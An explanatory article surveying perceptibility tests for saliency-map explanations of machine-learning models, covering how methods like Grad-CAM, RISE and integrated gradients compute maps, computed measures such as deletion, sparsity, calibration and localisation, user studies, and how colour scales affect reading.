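# Perceptibility tests for saliency explanations: what people can see in a saliency map and what the tests measure

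## What is a saliency map, and what does a perceptibility test ask of it?

A saliency map scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The parts are pixels or regions in an image and words in a text. Software usually displays the scores as colour over the input. Researchers use the maps to check what a model bases its decisions on, and some clinicians use them when they consult a model about a patient's care. A map serves these purposes only if the viewer can see what it marks, recognise it and read its importance correctly. This property is called perceptibility, and a perceptibility test is any measurement offered as evidence of it. Some tests show maps to people, while others apply a formula to the map without a human viewer.

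In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, a photograph of several sheep, one of them black, and found "cow" among the model's predictions. They then computed a separate map for each label, with redder colour for pixels that mattered more. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white animals, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained few black sheep. Each saliency map applies to one input, one model and one label, and shows only which pixels mattered and how much. The viewer has to infer that the colour of the wool caused the mistake.

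Vision scientists also use the phrase "saliency map" for a map that predicts which parts of a scene will draw people's eyes. These maps describe human viewers, and researchers check them against recorded eye movements. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) studies neural networks that make such predictions and treats the networks themselves as black boxes that need explaining. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) also uses saliency in the human sense, deriving the importance of each object in a scene from people's descriptions. The two senses sometimes get mixed. In a single sentence, *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), on image descriptions for people with low vision, describes salience maps as highlighting the most influential regions of an input and as "aligning model focus with human visual priorities".

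Perceptibility tests concern saliency maps that explain a model, and these need not match where people look. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared saliency maps from a model that answers questions about images with maps of where people looked when they answered the same questions. Over 1,374 pairs of question and image, the rank correlation was 0.136, which is better than the zero expected from random maps but far from agreement.

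### How the methods compute a map

A saliency method is the procedure that produces a saliency map. Methods differ in what they compute, so their maps show viewers different things.

The simplest saliency method uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for a class. One backward pass through the network gives the rate at which that score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the size of that rate is the pixel's saliency. The resulting maps tend to be noisy, with many pixels lit. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. At each unit that blocks negative values, the method sets the returning signal to zero if either that signal or the unit's original input is negative.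 The result is no longer a true gradient, as the method's inventors note, but the maps are much sharper.

Sharp pictures can still be uninformative. Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, applied to a photograph of a cat and a dog, gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog". Their method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of detected features (14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, another standard classifier). Grad-CAM weights each feature by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds the weighted features and keeps the positive part. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the result is a soft blob over the cat for "cat" and over the dog for "dog". Multiplying the blob by the guided backpropagation picture gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has fine detail inside the right region.

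Once a model's score has levelled off, its gradient is zero even for the feature that raised it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) addresses this with integrated gradients. The method blends gradually from a blank baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) builds on this method. It divides the image into overlapping segments and adds them to the map one at a time, always choosing the segment with the most integrated gradient per unit of area, so that the viewer sees whole regions instead of dots.

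RISE and sufficient input subsets work without access to the model's internals. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image (8,000 for ResNet50), runs the model on each masked copy and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. The sufficient input subsets method, from *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), looks for a small set of features that is enough on its own to keep the score above a chosen threshold. It masks features one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, and then restores the most recently masked features until the score passes the threshold again. The result is a yes or no for each feature rather than a graded value.

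### Faithfulness, and the deletion and insertion tests

Seven methods applied to one image can yield seven different maps, so people need a way to decide which to believe. The usual standard is faithfulness, which is whether a map reflects what the model relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and points out that an explanation can have either one without the other. If a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful map marks the grass, even though this looks wrong to most people. They would find a neat outline around the cow more convincing, but it would mislead them about what the model used.

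Many evaluations measure plausibility, sometimes by design. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the regions of seven artworks that they thought relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked seven saliency maps for each. This shows which method agrees best with human judgement, but not what the model used. Localisation tests, which score how well the highlighted area overlaps an area that people have marked, have the same limit. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that relies partly on the road to identify a car. A map that correctly highlights the road would lose marks in a test against the car's outline. Perceptibility is a separate property, since a viewer may clearly see that a map highlights grass and still find that explanation absurd.

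Selvaraju and colleagues' data show no trade-off between faithfulness and readability for the methods they compared. They had expected one because a fully faithful explanation would be the whole description of the model, which nobody could read. They measured faithfulness by covering patches of each image in turn and recording how far the score changed. Guided Grad-CAM's maps correlated with these changes better than guided backpropagation's did (rank correlations of 0.261 and 0.168, both low), and people also found them easier to read.

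Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure of faithfulness with no people in it, and proposed two. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the untouched image and note its score for the label.
2. Rank the pixels by saliency, highest first.
3. Set the top batch of pixels to a constant value, run the model again and note the new score.
4. Go on with the next batch until nothing of the image is left.
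5. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, the score drops early if the map ranks the right pixels highest, which makes the area under the curve small, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels in order of saliency and again takes the area under the curve, but here higher is better. On photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with ResNet50 as the model, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

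The choice of filling can affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because the classifier can mistake an oval patch restored to a blank canvas for a balloon. They avoid blur for deletion because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

The deletion and insertion tests both use altered images, and Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a network's scores may fall just because such images are unlike anything the network was trained on. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, checked this on 100 images. With 40 per cent of an image masked, the network's internal representation of it was already far from those of 500 unaltered test images. The representations of blurred images also shifted, though apparently less.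 *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion on the ground that its altered images start out close to the original, but the paper's insertion test starts from a black image rather than a blurred one. It also reports that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, which would explain why RISE does so well on insertion and why the paper's own method leads on deletion.

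Deletion and insertion use the saliency map only to set the order in which pixels are removed or restored. Gomez and colleagues rescaled one map's values several times without changing their order, producing versions that ranged from a broad glow to a narrow hot spot. All the versions got identical deletion and insertion scores, although a person would read quite different things from them.

### Where the term comes from

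The name "perceptibility testing" comes from *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), presented at a 2023 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They reviewed 25 papers that introduce saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods. They objected that evaluators wrote as if one ideal method should pass every test. They argued that any saliency map leaves out most of the model's workings, and that which omissions are acceptable depends on who is using the map and for what. They proposed a standard information sheet for each method, the saliency card, with ten attributes in three groups. The last column below shows how many of the 33 evaluations they filed under each attribute.

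| Group | Attribute | What it covers | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether repeated runs give the same map | none |
| Methodology | Hyperparameter dependence | How much the map depends on settings the user chooses | none |
| Methodology | Model agnosticism | How much access to the model's internals the method needs | none |
| Methodology | Computational efficiency | How much computing a map takes | none |
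| Methodology | Semantic directness | How complicated the quantity behind the scores is | none |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map responds to changes in the input as the model does | 15 |
| Sensitivity | Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the label | 2 |
| Sensitivity | Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model changes in a meaningful way | 8 |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | How few unnecessary features the map highlights | 3 |
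| Perceptibility | Perceptual correspondence | Whether the importance a viewer perceives matches the importance the features have | 5 |

The table omits faithfulness because Boggust and colleagues thought it too broad to be useful and divided it up, mainly among the three kinds of sensitivity. Deletion and insertion are listed under input sensitivity. Of the 33 evaluations in the last column, 25 concern how the map responds to the model and the data, and only eight concern how a person perceives it. Boggust and colleagues single out perceptual correspondence as an attribute that researchers barely know how to measure.

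Both parts of perceptibility are harder to make precise than their definitions suggest. A minimal map leaves out unnecessary features. Carter and colleagues call a feature unnecessary if the model would reach the same decision without it, but more than one set of features can be enough for a decision. In one beer review, they found three separate sets of words, each enough by itself for the model to predict a good aroma score. A map of any one set would be minimal, but it would leave out the other two. Minimality also doesn't depend on a viewer, so a map of a few scattered pixels can be minimal and mean nothing to the person looking at it.

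Perceptual correspondence compares the importance a viewer perceives in features with their actual importance to the model. The viewer has to read the map's scores correctly, and the scores have to reflect the model accurately. Someone who reads an unfaithful map perfectly still comes away with a false belief about the model. A poor result can therefore come from how the map is drawn or from the method that produced its scores. Boggust and colleagues recognize part of this problem, and accept comparisons with human-marked regions only where the model is known to rely on those regions.

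### Four questions under one word

Studies with human viewers have used perceptibility to address at least four different questions, and a saliency map can do well on one and badly on another.

*Does the viewer read the display correctly?* This question concerns visual encoding, or how the scores are turned into colours, contours or cut-outs, and testing it requires comparing viewers' answers with the scores. Few studies isolate it. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants from 21 countries looked at saliency maps for images with at least two different objects and said which object each map was meant to indicate, without knowing the text prompt behind it. A wrong answer could come from misreading the colours or from a map whose colour lay on the wrong object. One of the 31 maps each participant saw was an attention check, chosen because it covered its object well, and 98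 per cent got it right. This suggests that people can nearly always tell which object a well-placed map indicates, but it doesn't show whether they can judge finer differences in importance.

Some tests measure whether viewers can recognise what the map highlights. A person may know exactly where the colour lies but be unable to name the texture under it. For *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted, meaning a visual element that the method treats as a unit, and tried to match it to one of five candidates from the same class. They could pick up to three or decline to choose. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and, if so, described it in a word or two. In an earlier, simpler test, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers pictures made from photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which of the two was depicted.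 The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so even the better result is modest.

Models respond to features that people cannot see. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog too slightly for a person to notice, and VGG-16 then labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. No way of drawing the map would make the cause of that label recognisable, because nothing in the picture looks like an airliner. Carter and colleagues note a related problem with searching for the smallest set of features whose removal changes a decision, which can turn up artefacts that are hard to interpret. When viewers fail to recognise a highlight of this sort, the cause lies in the model, and the map should not be marked down for it.

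Some tests measure whether seeing the map helps the viewer understand the model, so they compare viewers' answers with the model's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues gave 54 workers pairs of explanations, one from VGG-16 and one from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both networks had labelled correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 for guided backpropagation, although workers in the naming study had misidentified the object in guided backpropagation pictures more often than not. People could apparently pick the better network from pictures in which they could not reliably name the object. But they may have preferred VGG-16's pictures merely because they looked tidier, which would show little understanding of the model.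 Gomez and colleagues point to a more demanding task from another group, in which viewers have to predict the network's output.

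## Which perceptibility tests can be run without a viewer?

Seven of the eight tests that Boggust and colleagues classified as perceptibility tests are calculations. A researcher supplies a saliency map, usually together with the model or with regions that people marked beforehand, and gets a number without anyone looking at the map. The exception is visual sharpening, from the paper that introduced SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Its inventors judged by eye whether the averaged maps looked sharper.

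| Test | Filed under | What the test calculates | What it needs besides the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimality | Minimality | Whether the model keeps its decision after losing any one highlighted feature | The model |
| Sparsity | Minimality | Highest score divided by mean score | Nothing |
| Visual sharpening | Minimality | Nothing; researchers look at the maps | A person |
| Luminosity calibration | Perceptual correspondence | Correlation between a cell's score and the effect of masking or restoring that cell | The model |
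| Pointing game, or hit rate | Perceptual correspondence | Whether the highest-scoring point lies in the marked region | Regions marked by people |
| Mean overlap | Perceptual correspondence | Area shared by the highlighted and marked regions, divided by their combined area | Regions marked by people |
| Localisation utility | Perceptual correspondence | How well the map picks out marked abnormalities in medical images | Regions marked by people |
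| Plausibility | Perceptual correspondence | How well the highlighted words agree with the words people consider decisive | Words chosen by people |

Much of the appeal of tests without a viewer is their lower cost. Gomez and colleagues, who proposed the sparsity and calibration measures, point out that studies with people are expensive and that most machine-learning researchers have no practice in running them.

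### Minimality and sparsity

The minimality test comes from Carter and colleagues, whose method marks each feature as either in or out. Call the highlighted set S. Let f(S) be the model's score for a decision when it sees only S, with a filler value everywhere else, and let τ be the score at which the model reaches that decision. The set passes if

f(S) ≥ τ, and f(S without i) < τ for every feature i in S.

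The model can reach its decision from the highlighted features alone, but not if any one of them is removed. Carter and colleagues proved that every set their method produces has this property.

The test checks only an approximate form of minimality, because it drops one feature at a time. For example, a model might call a beer review positive if it scores at least 0.85. Suppose it gives 0.90 to the words "good", "not" and "bad" together, less than 0.85 to any two of them, and 0.95 to "good" alone. The set of three passes the test because removing any one word lowers the score below 0.85, even though "good" is enough by itself. To rule out such cases, a researcher would have to try every smaller set, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

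The result also depends on the threshold and the filler. Carter and colleagues filled the gaps with each feature's average value in the data, because zeros changed the model's predictions more. On a graded map, the researcher must also choose the score above which a feature counts as highlighted.

The sparsity measure of Gomez and colleagues needs none of these choices. It stretches the map's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and then takes

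sparsity = highest score / mean score = 1 / mean score.

A map with a few bright cells on a dark background has a low mean and therefore a high sparsity. The best possible value equals the number of cells, which is 196 on a 14-by-14 grid, so finer grids allow higher values.

Many papers use the Gini index instead, which economists know as a measure of income inequality. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, give the formula for a map with d scores. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, write s(k) for the k-th of them, and compute

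G = 1 − 2 × Σ [s(k) / sum of all scores] × [(d − k + 0.5) / d].

The Gini index is 0 when all cells score the same and approaches 1 when a single cell out of many has all the importance. A third option is Shannon entropy, which is highest when importance is spread evenly. The measures can lead to different conclusions about the same maps. For example, maps with the scores (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0) both have a sparsity of 2, but their Gini indices are 0.5 and 0.4.

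All three formulas depend only on the values of the scores, not on their positions. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels leaves its sparsity unchanged, so a compact patch over a bird's head scores the same as those values scattered across the image. The formulas don't use the model either, so a map with a single bright pixel in an arbitrary corner gets the best possible score.

### Calibration, with a worked example

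Gomez and colleagues introduced calibration to cover what sparsity leaves out. They call a map perfectly calibrated if the ratio between any two cells' scores equals the ratio between the cells' effects on the model's score. To measure this, they run the deletion test and note how much the model's score drops at each step. If c(k) is the model's score after k steps, the drop at step k is

v(k) = c(k − 1) − c(k).

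The deletion correlation is the linear correlation between the drops in the model's score during the deletion test and the saliency scores of the cells masked at each step. The insertion correlation is the correlation between the rises in the model's score during the insertion test and the saliency scores of the cells revealed at each step.

Suppose two saliency maps score the cells of a four-cell image. Map A gives them 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and map B gives them 1, 0.15, 0.05 and 0, so both rank the cells in the same order. Suppose also that the model's score starts at 1, and masking the cells in that order lowers it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 in turn.

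| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency scores | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1, 0.15, 0.05, 0 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sparsity | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deletion correlation | 1 | 0.87 |

Map A's scores are exactly twice the drops, so its correlation is 1. For map B, the scores differ from their mean of 0.3 by 0.7, −0.15, −0.25 and −0.3, and the drops differ from their mean of 0.25 by 0.25, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25. The products of these paired differences add up to 0.255. The squared differences add up to 0.665 for the scores and 0.13 for the drops, so map B's correlation is 0.255 divided by the square root of 0.665 × 0.13, which is 0.87.

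Map B is sparser than map A but less calibrated. Its scores rate the first cell as nearly seven times as important as the second, when the true ratio is five to three. Sparsity and calibration therefore favor different maps, although both count as evidence of perceptibility, and the deletion test cannot distinguish between the maps.

A correlation of 0.87 overrates map B, and linear correlation can overrate a map even more. A map with scores of 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 also gets a deletion correlation of 1, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Yet it gives half the maximum score to a cell that has no effect on the model's output. By Gomez and colleagues' definition, which compares ratios, the map is badly calibrated. Stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 before display would fix this by turning the map into map A.

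The effect of masking a cell also depends on which cells are already masked. Suppose a model can recognise an owl from either eye. Masking the first eye has no effect and masking the second has a large effect, although the two eyes matter equally. A map that gives both eyes the same score then looks miscalibrated.

The name "luminosity calibration" also overstates what the formula measures. Boggust and colleagues describe it as the most direct test of perceptual correspondence because it checks whether a feature's brightness matches its importance. But the calculation uses the saliency scores, not the brightness on the screen. Software then turns the scores into colours for a viewer to read, and the test gives the same result whether the colour scheme is clear or confusing.

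In 2022, Gomez and colleagues applied their measures to a ResNet50 that classifies photographs of birds. They compared five methods that explain a model after training. Three of these, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, are variants of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
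| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 |

The insertion correlations are close to zero, and Gomez and colleagues remark that random values would reflect the effect on the model's score about as well. They don't fault the methods for this, because none was designed for calibration. RISE has the highest deletion correlation but the second-lowest insertion correlation, so whether its scores match the cells' importance depends on whether one removes cells or restores them.

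Gomez and colleagues left open whether sparsity or calibration is related to what people perceive. To find out, they suggested showing viewers maps from several methods, recording how well the viewers predict the model's output with each, and checking which measure ranks the methods in the same order as the viewers' accuracy does. They also warned that differences between methods might be too small to detect, because maps had made little difference to viewers' understanding in earlier studies.

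### Localisation and plausibility scores

In localisation tests, annotators draw a box or an outline around the object in the original image before the saliency map exists, and a program later compares the map with it. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a survey of explanations for models that detect objects, defines several versions. The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring point falls inside the box, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses. The energy-based pointing game divides the total saliency inside the box by the total saliency of the whole map. Overlap scores use a threshold to turn the map into a yes-or-no mask, then divide the area shared by the mask and the outline by the area they cover together.

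These versions can rank the same maps differently. Suppose the object fills the first two cells of the image in the worked example. Maps A and B both pass the pointing game, because the first cell has the highest value in each. On the energy-based version, B scores higher, with 0.96 to A's 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the overlap score is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, because B highlights only one of the object's two cells. With a threshold of 0.1, B scores 1 and A scores 0.67, because A also highlights the third cell. One measure in the survey avoids choosing a single threshold by computing the overlap at many thresholds and taking the area under the curve.

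A correct map also scores worse on localisation tests when the model relies on the background, as with the car and the road. Suppose the first two cells of the four-cell image show grass, the last two show a cow, and the model recognises the cow mainly by the grass, with the same drops as before. Map A is still perfectly calibrated, with a deletion correlation of 1, but it fails the pointing game and gets an energy-based score of 0.2. A false map that put all its saliency on the cow would pass the pointing game and get an energy-based score of 1, and its advantage over a correct map would grow with the model's reliance on the background.

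Boggust and colleagues warn that even high-performing models have turned out to rely on spurious features, which happen to go with the right answer in the training data. Their condition for using localisation tests is that the model is known to rely on the marked region. This condition is therefore hard to meet, and people usually consult a saliency map because they don't know what the model relies on.

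Researchers also disagree about what a localisation score measures. Boggust and colleagues classify the pointing game under perceptual correspondence. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad place it, with the energy-based and overlap versions, under fidelity to the model, or faithfulness. A related test compares the map with records of where people looked instead of hand-drawn boxes. *There is More to Attention* (2025), a paper on explaining image models called vision transformers, treats a match with these records as plausibility and argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because it directly assesses "human interpretability". The people who drew the boxes or whose gaze was recorded saw only the original image, not the map, so a map drawn in colours that nobody can tell apart would score just as well.

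For text, annotators mark a rationale, the words they think justify a label. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods on language models, computes three plausibility scores from these rationales. Token-level F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that the annotators also marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the map highlights. IoU-F1 counts a rationale as matched only if the words both highlighted and marked make up more than half of all the words highlighted or marked. The third score uses the map's graded scores without a fixed threshold, taking the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for highlighting a word varies.

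Suppose annotators mark four words of a review and a map highlights five, including three of the marked words. Precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.75, which gives a token-level F1 of 0.67. The two sets share three of six distinct words, so the match fails under IoU-F1, which requires an overlap of more than half. If the map had highlighted one fewer wrong word, the overlap would be three out of five and the match would succeed. As with images, the test assumes that the model relies on the same evidence as people do. A sentiment model may instead rely on the name of a brewery that tends to get good reviews, and a map that correctly highlights the name scores lower because no annotator would mark it.

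### Is a sparser map easier to read?

Researchers still use sparsity as a proxy for ease of understanding. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad classify the ratio of highest to mean score under "cognitive relief" because they reason that a narrow focus reduces the viewer's mental load. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) treats higher Gini values as a sign of "sparse and comprehensible" maps. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, uses the Gini index, entropy and two other measures of concentration to assess "how easily a user can interpret the explanations".

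Suwal and colleagues found a case where this assumption seemed to fail. They studied models that recognise traffic signs and asked whether pruning, which removes the less important connections in a network, makes saliency maps clearer. Because observers are biased, they measured comprehensibility with the Gini index instead of judging the maps by eye. On a set of American signs, pruning after training raised or lowered the index by at most 0.01, while pruning before training lowered it by up to 0.25. But when they looked at the maps, they found the outline of a pedestrian clearer in those from the pruned models, and they concluded that the index had failed to capture the improvement. They may be right, but no other viewers checked their impression.

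The index can also penalize a correct map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) studies aerial and satellite images, where a single kind of land cover may fill most of the picture. In one image labelled "forest", a method that covers patches of the image and measures how the model's score changes spread importance widely and got a Gini index of 0.08. Another method, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, got 0.47. According to the paper, a widely spread map may be the accurate one when forest covers nearly the whole image, and concentrating importance on one spot doesn't necessarily make a map easier to interpret.

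Two studies from 2026 report people's judgements alongside computed scores. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared gradient maps from three versions of an image classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the model, and one with adversarial training plus a step inside the network that blurs its intermediate features. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated each map from 1 to 5, then chose the most comprehensible of the three versions. The test images came from FMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs.

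| Training | Gini index (FMNIST) | Gini index (CIFAR-10) | "Sufficient information" (1 to 5) | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.49 | 2.08 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | 0.68 | 2.99 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 0.73 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 58% |

The least sparse maps came last, as the usual assumption predicts. The other two versions were almost equally sparse, but more than twice as many students chose the one with blurring. They often described the maps from plain adversarial training as "sharper but incomplete" and complained that these left out the structure around the object. Sparsity formulas ignore position, so they would not detect this difference. The study is a limited test of perceptibility because the maps came from different models, and so differed in more than sparsity, and because the students gave opinions rather than answering questions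 that could show whether they had read a map correctly.

The other study is evidence against sparsity altogether, though it tested bar charts, not images. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with the help of a model. Across 3,735 reviews, they decided whether each case was a risk, and said how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The explanations showed Shapley values, which divide a model's output among the input features using a rule from game theory. The study compared eight of the ways to define what the model would do without a feature, and kept the display otherwise identical.

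None of the standard measures Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tried, including sparsity and deletion scores, was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The version with the sparsest explanations on average had 0.68 times the average odds of a "clear" rating, while the clearest version, at 1.52 times, ranked only fifth of eight in sparsity. Lower confidence isn't necessarily a fault here, because no version made participants' decisions more accurate, yet several made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that results may differ for images and text. A bar chart labels each feature, so its reader doesn't have to work out what a patch of colour covers, as the reader of a saliency map does.

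Whether any computed score predicts what people understand also remains open, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In its experiment with 200 participants, even fully correct explanations helped only some of them predict an AI system's decisions.

### Who wants a minimal map?

Even a perfect measure of minimality would matter to only some users. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had worked with saliency methods, and asked how much each attribute mattered for their work. Two called minimality essential, three nice to have and four unimportant.

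One of the two was a computational biologist who trains models on long chains of amino acids and passes the saliency maps to biochemists, who check whether the model has learned something biologically sensible. Without minimality, the biochemists might have to work through the interactions of hundreds of amino acids. Boggust and colleagues add that the preference could reverse for tasks with chains of only nine, where a map can show every influential amino acid and still be easy to read.

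A developer of saliency methods wanted less minimal maps. The developer examines a few inputs closely to check that a model hasn't picked up spurious features, and worried that a minimal map might show only the features necessary for the prediction and leave out others the model also uses. A radiologist who was new to saliency methods didn't expect a minimal map either. Radiologists are used to noise in medical images and use it to judge how uncertain a measurement is.

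These are the stated preferences of nine people, four of them from the researchers' own professional network, and nobody tested how well they read either kind of map. They split evenly into three groups in their opinions on perceptual correspondence. The three who called it essential were the radiologist, a researcher who studies model fairness, and another developer of saliency methods.

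## Do viewers read the right importance from the display?

People who use a saliency map see colours, lines or cut-outs rather than scores. The software that draws these may hide differences between scores, and viewers may misread the differences that remain. The computed tests don't use the display, so they can't detect either problem.

### From scores to brightness

Software rescales a map's scores before drawing it, to fit the brightness levels a screen can show, usually 0 to 255. The highest score typically gets the brightest level, whatever its value. A map with the scores 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 therefore produces the same picture as one with the scores 0.01, 0.006, 0.004 and 0, although the features in the second map had a hundredth of the influence.

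The way scores are drawn can make a saliency method look worse than it is. Another group had reported that pictures of integrated gradients stayed largely the same when a trained network's parameters were replaced with random values, which suggested that the method ignored what the network had learned. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, attributed this to the pictures' use of absolute values, which made evidence for a label look the same as evidence against it. When they kept the signs, maps of handwritten digits highlighted whole pen strokes for the trained network and looked disjointed for the randomised ones. The total of the scores also fell towards zero as they randomised the network, but even the signed pictures didn't show this because they didn't reflect the size of the scores.

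A few very high scores can also make most of a map invisible. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, drew an integrated gradients map for a photograph that a model had labelled "fireboat", with brightness proportional to the score. The resulting picture showed the water jets on the left of the boat, but not the boat itself or the jets on its right. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7 per cent of the total importance. Across 63 images and three saliency methods, covering 80 per cent of the importance took about 150,000 of an image's roughly one million pixels.

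To see three quarters of the importance in the fireboat map, a viewer would have to see pixels with only a twenty-fifth of the highest score. If the top pixel has a brightness of 255, these pixels have a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend clipping, which gives all scores above a cut-off the same maximum brightness. When they clipped the top 1 per cent of pixels, the faint pixels rose from a twenty-fifth to a fifth of the maximum brightness, or about 50, which is visible. However, viewers can no longer tell the highest scores apart, so the top pixel in this map looks the same as one with a fifth of its score.

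Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues tested whether experts liked this trade-off by asking five ophthalmologists to compare displays for a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Two of the five assessed each image. They first graded the disease from a photograph of the retina, then chose which of two side-by-side displays of the same scores better supported their assessment. Over 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped display about two to one. They complained that the unclipped display missed important features, but the clipped display more often highlighted irrelevant features. The clipping was heavier than in the fireboat example, with a cut-off at the top 5 per cent and the lowest 30 per cent set to zero. The researchers concluded that this was probably too aggressive.

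In a second comparison, of 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped display, again by about two to one. Outlines leave the photograph underneath visible. Before drawing them, the software fills small holes in the highlighted area and removes stray specks, which can delete small features. The doctors cited missing features in 31 of the 36 cases where they didn't prefer the outlines.

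These are preferences, and the model may use features that a doctor considers irrelevant. In one image, the clipped map highlighted a notch that had nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suspect that images from some makes of camera included more patients with certain grades of the disease, so the model learned to use the notch as a clue. A doctor could reasonably rate the display lower for showing the notch, but a developer would need to know about it.

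### Colour scales and expectations

Vision researchers have found that viewers also expect darker colours to stand for larger quantities, which is called the dark-is-more bias. In a common experiment, participants see a grid of coloured cells showing made-up data on sightings of alien animals, and use a legend to decide whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. They answer faster when the legend assigns dark colours to larger numbers, and also when it puts the label "greater" at the top.

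The expectation that darker areas stand for more, known as the dark-is-more bias, can reverse on a dark background. According to *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication* (2022), people also expect areas that look more opaque to stand for more. The two expectations agree on a white background, where dark areas look more opaque. On a black background, light areas look more opaque, which can cancel or override the dark-is-more bias. *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023) adds that people may expect the centre of concentric rings, as on a weather map, to mark the highest values, and that a strong association between a colour and the subject, such as light yellow with sunshine, can also override the dark-is-more bias.

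Many saliency heatmaps use bright colours for high scores, although viewers tend to read darker colours as higher values (the dark-is-more bias). Grad-CAM's blobs have concentric rings of colour, like those on a weather map, which may still help viewers find the peak. When the map is laid over a photograph, the photograph's light and dark areas may make the same colour look opaque in one place and washed out in another. The colour experiments used simple charts, so it is uncertain how strongly these biases affect the way people read saliency maps.

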